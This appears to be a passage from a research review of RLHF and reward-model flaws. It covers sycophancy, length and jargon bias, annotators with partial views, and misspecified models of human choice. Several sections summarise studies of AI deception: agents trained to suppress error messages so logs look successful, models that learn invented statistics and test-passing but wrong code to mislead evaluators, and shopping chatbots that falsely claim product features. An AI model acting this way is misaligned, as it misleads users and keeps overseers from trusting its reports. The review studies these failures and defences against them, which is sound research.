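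A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues avoids this problem by using statements known to be false. For 266 common misconceptions, crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to spot. The persuasive answers were unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to select each from 4,096 drafts.

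The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction without reasons 95% of the time. One of these corrections read only "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The preference for the longer, sycophantic answer could therefore partly be a preference for answers that give reasons.

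More recent results suggest that annotators don't strongly prefer agreement for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and rewrote the answers to be more flattering. People chose the flattering version about half the time. Reward models chose it at a similar rate, but commercial AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

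In both experiments, people chose between answers to someone else's beliefs or opinions. A paid annotator has no reason to feel pleased when an answer praises a stranger's view of modern art, but users who rate their own conversations have reason to be pleased when an answer praises their views. These results may therefore understate the bias in feedback collected from a product's users.

### Confident and expert-sounding tone

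"Authoritative" ranks second among the 23 features in Sharma and colleagues' chart, directly after matching the user's beliefs. Its effect has the same limit of about six percentage points. *From Lists to Emojis* found an affirmative tone in 7.3% of the answers that Chatbot Arena users chose and 6.5% of those they rejected. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answer with that tone in 89% of pairs that were otherwise identical.

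An authoritative answer may win because it is correct. People who know a subject tend to write with more authority, and the same may hold for stronger chatbots, so we can't conclude from the human figures that annotators reward confidence itself.

Technical jargon, which also makes an answer sound expert, offers a clearer test. In the training comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. When the researchers added jargon to an answer and kept the rest similar, people liked the version with jargon less than the training data would suggest. Reward models still tended to score it higher, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. We would expect this if better answers in the training data contained more jargon and the reward models learned to reward the jargon as well as the quality.

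Reward models disagreed with people just as often about vague answers, which make many broad claims and support none of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. For example, an annotator can more easily catch a wrong date for a treaty than disprove a claim that the treaty "had far-reaching effects."

### What a reward model learned from one dataset

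*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained without Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons and one trained with it. The dataset contains 160,800 pairs of answers, and annotators chose the more helpful or more harmless answer in each pair.

GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers called the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler" features. They then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

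Training mostly had the intended effect. Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterward, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence still raised the score, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40. The reward model therefore favored eloquence before it was trained on the human comparisons, and that training weakened the preference.

The researchers also counted how often the trained model gave the higher score to the answer that the annotator had rejected, which they call alignment resistance. This happened in 26% of pairs:

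| Reward model's ranking after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Still matches the annotator | 48% | 86% |
| Newly matches the annotator | 26% | 74% |
| Still contradicts the annotator | 18% | 34% |
| Newly contradicts the annotator | 8% | 47% |

The last column covers only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo found no such difference in 73% of all pairs.

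The last column shows that where the reward model continued to contradict the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too, so "resistance" may not be a failure to learn. Either the two models make the same errors, or many of these labels were wrong and the reward model was right not to copy them. A 26% error rate is also about what noisy labels would produce, given that the InstructGPT contractors disagreed with one another on 27% of comparisons. The 8% of pairs that the model ranked correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards are harder to explain by bad labels, although GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on only about half of those.

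To test for spoiler features, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the dataset in a different tone but with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. A more positive tone therefore changed the ranking only rarely.

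### When people want the feature

Annotators are often right to reward length. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative, and someone who asks how to contest a parking fine probably needs more than one sentence. A preference for long answers is a bias only to the extent that it remains when the extra words add nothing. To measure this bias, researchers have to compare answers that differ in length but not in content, and every way of doing this leaves something uncontrolled.

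Statistical adjustment, which Sharma et al. and Revel et al. used, accounts only for qualities that someone thought to measure, and only as accurately as a language model can label them. Pairing answers that have equal ratings, as in *Verbalized Sampling*, doesn't control for anything the rating leaves out. Editing answers gives the researcher more control, but it works better for some features than for others. A researcher can remove bold type without changing the wording, but has to add words to make an answer longer.

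In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions cortisol levels. It contains more jargon but also more advice, so a reader who chose it would not necessarily be making a mistake.

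Their comparison of people with models has two further weaknesses. First, annotators could declare a tie, but the researchers counted a pair as favouring the altered version only if the majority chose it. This inflates the disagreement, because a model that picked the altered version when people saw no difference counted as disagreeing with them. Second, edited pairs make the feature conspicuous. Someone who sees the same answer twice, once with padding, will notice the padding, but may miss it when two unrelated answers differ in a dozen ways. People's dislike of a feature in edited pairs is therefore weak evidence that it did not influence their ordinary labels.

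Subject to these limits, the experiments support treating the features differently. People appear to want lists, at least in short factual answers, so removing all reward for them would override a real preference. People do not appear to want jargon or vagueness, and the reward models score both too highly by the annotators' own standard. Length falls in between because its value depends on what the extra words contain.

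Even a preference people sincerely hold can mislead training. *From Lists to Emojis* points out that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. If a list and a better explanation earn the same reward, training will tend to produce the list first, even for people who would have preferred a paragraph.

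## Errors and consequences that annotators cannot see

An annotator who ignores length, layout and flattery can still reward the worse answer, because they may not see everything that makes an answer good or bad. When ChatGPT searches the web before answering, the user can rate the answer without seeing the pages it drew on. Other facts don't exist yet at the time of rating, such as whether a recommended laptop will suit its buyer.

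### An annotator with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in this situation. In their model, an AI system produces a sequence of states s, which includes every command it ran and every result. The annotator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequences could have produced it. If G(s) is the true value of a sequence, the annotator judges the log by its expected value:

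V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all sequences s

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(κ [V(o) − V(o′)])

Here κ is the choice sharpness, or how reliably the annotator picks the option that seems better. This is the Bradley–Terry model, except that the annotator compares estimated values instead of true ones. The model does not assume that the annotator is careless or biased.

The developer fits the usual formula, as if the annotator had seen everything. If each sequence always produces the same log, the reward model learns V(o) up to a constant, given enough comparisons. Training then favours whatever looks best in the log. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO.

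The simplest example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second package, CUDA. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, attempt CUDA with normal error messages, or attempt it with those messages suppressed. Hiding a failure subtracts one more point, because people dislike it.

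A successful installation appears in the log either way. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time and that the annotator considers the two explanations equally likely. The annotator then values a log without CUDA at −2.

| Strategy | True value | Value judged from the log |
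|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt CUDA, log errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, suppress errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to suppress errors. The user loses half a point per run on average, while the feedback records a gain of one point. The training has this effect until the annotator is more than 5/6 sure that a log with no error messages hides a failure.

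A more suspicious annotator causes a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the annotator is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The agent should now stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but that leaves a silent log, which the annotator values at −4.4. Attempting CUDA and logging the errors is worth −2.5, and the annotator values it correctly. Attempting CUDA and suppressing the errors appears slightly worse, at −2.86. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to log the errors, because the annotator can then see that the agent hid nothing.

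### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both through the annotator's average errors under a policy:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases overestimation and has a higher apparent value, and overjustification if it reduces underestimation but has a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting proving to an adviser how much work they did last week. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

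Their main theorem follows from the equation. Suppose RLHF selects a policy with a lower true value than the best policy, and the best policy does not look best to annotators. The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best one, so it must make annotators overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. The theorem limits the forms this failure can take but doesn't estimate how often it happens. It also doesn't require the system to intend anything, since training reinforces whatever produces the better log.

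Annotators who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would not make these errors on average. In the first case, an annotator who knew that the agent always suppressed errors would read every silent log as a failure and correctly value the strategy at 3.0. But annotators usually judge outputs without knowing the policy that produced them, and the policy changes during training.

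### When choices reveal the true objective

A developer who knew what annotators believed could try to correct for those beliefs, and Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes works. Even with unlimited comparisons, the developer cannot rule out any change to the rewards that averages out to zero under the annotator's beliefs. If no such change is possible, apart from adding a constant, the developer can recover the true objective.

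In the CUDA example, the developer cannot see whether the agent suppressed error messages, because a successful installation leaves the same log either way. The developer's choices therefore depend only on the average reward of the two cases. If the developer considers them equally likely, a true reward of 10 for each would produce the same choices as rewards of 110 for success with suppression and −90 for success without it. A policy trained on the second pair of rewards would suppress errors.

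In a similar example, the objective can be recovered. An agent installs Python and then, optionally, the package NumPy, whose installer reports only failures by default. If NumPy installs without a message, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing Python. The values of the other logs determine the value of stopping, and the value of installing NumPy without a message then follows from how the annotator rates the log that both outcomes share.

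Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of these examples, with a simulated annotator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best strategy in all four. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one success to luck because the annotator's choices did not determine the objective. In the fourth version, which had even odds, the corrected method still suppressed errors.

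If knowing the annotator's beliefs exactly would be enough to recover the objective, small errors in modelling those beliefs do limited damage. The greater difficulty is learning what the beliefs are, because they differ between people and nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what annotators expect about a few features that matter to them.

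*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler change for cases where the reward model understands the visible evidence no better than the annotator does. The developer trains the reward model on what the annotator saw instead of the full record. In the CUDA example, a reward model trained on full records learns to score a hidden failure −2, the value annotators gave to the silent log, while one trained only on logs learns to score a visible failure −4. If the developer later gives the log-trained model the full record, it might recognise the hidden failure and score it accordingly, though the paper claims only that this could work in theory.

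### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF and asked people to judge the answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, although most people would need about a quarter of an hour just to read the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

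For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on public comparisons from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
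|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy improved little or not at all, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In one reading condition, the evaluators finished with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

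Less effort does not explain the decline, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). After RLHF, the model in the reading task gave invented statistics and more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and the model in the programming task wrote tangled code that passed the students' tests. In one case, its program passed the evaluator's checks and the earlier model's program failed them, although the earlier program passed more of the full set of tests (58.3% against 26.8%). When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

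A later theoretical paper, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), analyses how small changes in reward can cause large changes in behaviour. It cites the 9.4-point rise in approval, together with a 1.8-point fall in correctness, as evidence that RLHF can move a model towards persuasive but false arguments.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and in a forum version of the critique they add that this has happened in practice.

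The human judgements remain informative about the answers that people saw. Skilled evaluators approved many more wrong answers from the second version of each model than from the first. The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have produced that second version. The programming result was already weak evidence about pairwise feedback, because its reward came from two tests rather than comparisons. The models are also far smaller and older than those in use in 2026, so the experiment is now more useful as a demonstration of what could go wrong than as an estimate of how often it does.

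### Judging advice before its results arrive

Even an annotator with the full record cannot see the future. Much of the value of advice depends on what the person does with it, so an annotator who rates advice immediately has to predict the outcome, and the advice itself influences the prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing the same conversation:

foresight value = expected utility under the beliefs the person holds after the conversation

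hindsight value = expected utility under a separate model of what happens next

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic, but this does not raise the hindsight value, because the separate model does not read the chatbot's claims. Although that model may be inaccurate, the chatbot cannot earn reward by making it less accurate.

Liang and colleagues compared the two in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendation and course advising. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of product features that was hidden from the customer, who might need, say, a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing gave a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product gave −1. The utility of a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable set cost $400 got 0.8.

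A larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons per task. In one condition, it chose right after talking to the chatbot and making its decision. In the other, it first learned how the decision had turned out, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. The resulting chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the options had it.

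The researchers then recruited 200 people to use one of two shopping chatbots, one trained with each kind of feedback. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Training feedback | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
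|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

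Human participants judged the finished chatbots, but a language model supplied all the training comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how far human annotators would have pushed the chatbot in the same direction. The purchases were also imaginary, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The "future" that participants discovered was a fact in the product table, which the researchers could have shown them from the start.

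Simulation is most convincing for outcomes like this, where the relevant facts are already recorded. Simulating how a career change or a course of treatment will turn out requires a model of the world, which may be wrong. Hindsight training removes the reward for distorting the prediction but does not make the prediction accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may be inadequate for decisions whose effects unfold in several stages.

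### Longer tasks and better-equipped annotators

Annotators tend to miss more of what happened as systems do more work per request. Suppose a record contains one serious fault and the annotator has time to check ten steps chosen at random. The annotator will find the fault half the time in a record of 20 steps, but only 5% of the time in one of 200. A lack of expertise can also limit what annotators see, since someone who cannot follow a proof learns little from having every line of it.

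The number of steps an agent takes matters less when the result is easy to check. A user who asks for a working website can open it and try the links, but this will not reveal security flaws in the code. Similarly, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that people can distinguish a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced only by checking, and that preference training usually skips this step because of its cost.

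Annotators can be given more time, better tools and more evidence. More time clearly helps in some tasks. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. But one of the two reward models for that task was also based on judgements made without a time limit, and training on it still produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors. If that result survives the criticism of the code, a policy can exploit a reward even when the annotators were not rushed.

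More evidence also helps only if it is informative. An agent that writes its own progress report can make it reassuring, and a very detailed log may take the annotator more time to read than it saves. Lang and colleagues suggest letting annotators question the system about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that the answers reflect what the system detected. Evidence from a source the agent does not control, such as an automatic record of the commands it ran, avoids this problem.

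*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea. A second model reads the agent's full record and reports anything deceptive, a third checks the report against the record, and the agent loses reward for each confirmed deception. In the CUDA example with even odds, suppressing errors looks one point better than logging them, and a failure occurs in half the runs. To remove that advantage, the penalty per hidden failure would have to exceed two points if the checker caught every one, or four points if it caught only half.

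The method outperformed the strongest alternative by 26.0% in reducing deception on a role-playing task. It also increased honest success at searching for answers and shopping online, and the gains persisted when the model reading the record was weaker than the agent. However, the agents had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method's guarantee holds only if the final checker's errors stay small. An AI checker can read records that no annotator has time for, but someone still has to verify that it reads them correctly. To limit the cost, Lang and colleagues suggest having people examine a few cases with full evidence and judge many more from a partial view.

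## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A reward model can learn the wrong preferences even from an annotator who sees everything, judges carefully and answers sincerely. Inferring what people want from their choices requires an assumption about how they choose, and that assumption may be wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated grid with a small reward near the start and a larger one further off. A person who looks only four moves ahead goes to the small reward. An observer who assumes that people look all the way ahead concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about how a person chooses harmed the inference far more than differences in which irrationality the person had.

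A developer cannot work out how people choose just by collecting more of their choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single dataset cannot reveal both what someone wants and how they choose, even if the learner favours simple explanations. The developer has to assume one to infer the other, and most assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call this a reasonable hypothesis but point out that only evidence about people can settle whether it is correct.

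### Summed reward and regret

The Bradley–Terry model leaves open what goes into a score. For clips of behaviour, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards that the agent collected during the clip, and nearly everyone after them did the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes, the two models are:

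summed reward: P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σr(A) − Σr(B))

regret: P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

regret = V(start) − [Σr + V(end)]

V is the total reward the best possible behaviour would collect from a given position onwards. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal five squares away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

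| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| V(start) | −5 | −5 |
| V(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

If people choose by summed reward, they should split evenly between these clips. If they choose by regret, about 98% should prefer the first, since σ(4) is 0.98. The same problem arises in chess or football, where nothing is won or lost until late in the game, so most short clips have the same summed reward.

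Under the summed-reward model, people's choices also may not determine the objective. If every move earned 1 point instead of losing 1, the best policy would be to stay away from the goal forever. Yet the model would predict the same choices between clips of equal length, because the change adds the same amount to both clips' totals. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret always identifies the best policies, but that choices based on summed reward sometimes do not.

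The two models make the same predictions when both clips start from the same position and run until the task ends. V(start) is then the same for both clips and V(end) is zero, so only the summed rewards differ. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there.

### What people did in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost 1 or 2 depending on the road. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted.

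Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, for the option people chose. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. But even the regret model left most of the variation in individual choices unexplained.

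With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did so. The researchers had added some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it performed worse than a van moving at random.

The regret model requires annotators to recognise good decisions. The participants had just learned the rules and practised the game, but someone watching an unfamiliar task may not know which moves are wasted. Knox and colleagues expect their model to fit less well on such tasks.

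### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The summed-reward model describes people's choices poorly, yet systems trained on it often work well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is because a developer who fits the model to regret-based choices recovers the advantage of each move and treats it as a reward. In the grid example, a step towards the goal loses nothing compared with the best move, so its advantage is 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the step loses one point and undoing it loses another.

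The mistake is harmless if the numbers are exact. An agent that maximises them follows the same best policies as before and learns them faster, because the score for each move already accounts for its later consequences. But comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every score, and that constant can change the agent's behaviour. With 1.5 added, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back loses 0.5, so the agent gains a point each time it steps forward and back, and it never finishes. With 0.5 added instead, each such loop loses a point, so the agent heads straight for the goal.

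Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences. In 75 of 1,080 runs, agents that treated the learned values as rewards performed differently from agents that took the highest-valued move. In 73 of those 75 runs, whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost points predicted which agent did better. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with nothing more to gain, moved the constant towards its proper value, but not all the way.

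The explanation also applies to chatbots. Developers commonly train a chatbot as if the conversation ended with each answer. This is hard to justify if scores measure only immediate reward, because a clarifying question gives the user nothing yet. If annotators judge by regret, they already give the question credit for the better answer it makes possible, and the system can safely pick the highest-scoring reply at each turn. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations. Which one is right depends on whether annotators of conversations really look ahead, and the van experiment cannot show whether they do.

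### What the annotator expects the agent to do next

Regret compares behaviour with the best that could follow, which the agent may not be able to achieve. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. An annotator who assumes that the car will not slip prefers the cliff road. If the trained car steers imperfectly, training on that preference will lead it to take the cliff road and sometimes go over the edge. This annotator has seen everything that happened but is wrong about what comes next, unlike Lang and colleagues' annotators, who were unsure what had already happened.

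In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the annotator values each clip by what they imagine the agent would do afterwards. Suppose a safe option is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a position where the right move wins a point and the wrong move loses one. An annotator who expects the agent to make the right move 80% of the time values the risky option at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the trained agent makes the right move only 40% of the time, the risky option is actually worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, less than the safe one. The annotator therefore does best to imagine the most capable agent that this round of training could produce, which may be better than the current agent but still imperfect.

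The researchers prove that if the annotator's valuation of a move is off by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. The proof assumes noiseless choices about single moves. With γ = 0.99, an error of one point could make the policy lose up to 100 points, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks.

They also simulated an agent on a grid with two cliff squares. The agent makes some of its moves at random, and they varied how often the annotator believed this happens. The table shows average returns.

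| Random moves the annotator expects | Agent makes 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent with 10% random moves, an annotator who expected perfect play did better than one with accurate beliefs. Assuming the worst is not a safe default, since underrating the perfect agent lowered the result by at least 4.4 points, compared with 0.8 to 3.6 points for overrating the most error-prone agent.

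An experiment then tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. Participants saw a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video, and then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

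The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, after attention checks and balancing of the groups, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious in general, whatever they think of this car's abilities. The experiment shows that what annotators have recently seen can shift their choices, but it is weaker evidence that the shift comes from their beliefs about the car's abilities.

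### Preferences that go in a circle

Every model so far gives each option a single score, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A careful person can break this rule. Suppose someone compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
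| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose a person compares responses on accuracy, brevity and clarity, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. Response A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The rule is sensible and the person applies it consistently, but no set of scores can reproduce their choices, because the preferences form a cycle.

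A reward model will produce scores anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training finds the scores whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data:

minimise the sum over pairs of (frequency of the pair) × KL(real choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities)

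The frequencies make no difference if some set of scores fits every pair exactly. In a cycle they matter a great deal. Suppose the person follows the rule 75% of the time, and the developer compares A with C less often than the other pairs:

| | Real choices | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, A–C a tenth as common | Fitted, A–C absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 50% | 69% | 75% |
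| B over C | 75% | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| A over C | 25% | 50% | 83% | 90% |

The person prefers C to A throughout, but the reward model may give them equal scores or score A much higher, depending only on which pairs the developer collected. Pukdee and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model's requirement of a consistent ordering as a well-known limitation. Their theorem does not address how often one person's judgements of AI answers form cycles.

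Developers can check how well the Bradley–Terry model fits their data by testing whether odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If A beat C only 60% of the time in direct comparisons, that would count against the model, even though the preferences form no cycle.

Passing the check does not show that the scores measure what people want. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model always fits when the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources, as when a developer takes every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's. If the strong model also uses more headings, headings will raise the score even if nobody preferred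 them.

Replacing the logistic curve matters less. Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal curve instead. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, compared with 90% under the logistic curve. Dumoulin and colleagues work out a wider family of choice rules and show that training recovers the annotator's underlying preferences if the model and the annotator follow the same rule. A mismatch can produce badly tuned policies. But any rule that gives each answer one score, and predicts that the higher score usually wins, cannot represent a cycle.

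### When annotators differ only in care

The usual formula also assumes that everyone chooses with the same sharpness κ. For a single person, getting κ wrong doesn't change the ranking. Skalse and Abate report that the standard model of a noisily rational person tolerates any error in κ, because the error only scales the rewards up or down. The scale still affects how strongly training optimizes for reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling η.

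Their result concerns one person whose reliability, κ, stays constant. Problems can arise when annotators have the same preferences but differ in reliability. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. A hurried annotator with κ = 0.5 compares A with C, and a careful one with κ = 2 compares B with C.

| Comparison | True gap | κ | Share choosing the better answer | Gap the developer infers |
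|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

The developer concludes that B is better than A and predicts that 73% of people would choose B, although both annotators would usually choose A. A direct comparison of A and B would reveal the mistake, but reward-model data rarely includes one. The error becomes systematic if careful annotators judge one kind of answer and hurried annotators judge another. The next section covers the further problems that arise when annotators want different things.

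### When a small modelling error stays small

No theory of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether using a nearly correct one leads to inferring a nearly correct reward. The main results on this question come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers rewards from what people do instead of asking them to compare options. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications of this method.

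Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In tasks with continuous actions, a human model can be almost perfect everywhere and still lead to a badly wrong reward. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, the error stays in proportion:

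expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ modelled behaviour)

The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that raising the reward for something never makes a person less inclined to choose it, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. When the condition holds, halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the model of these players became more accurate, the inferred reward steadily improved.

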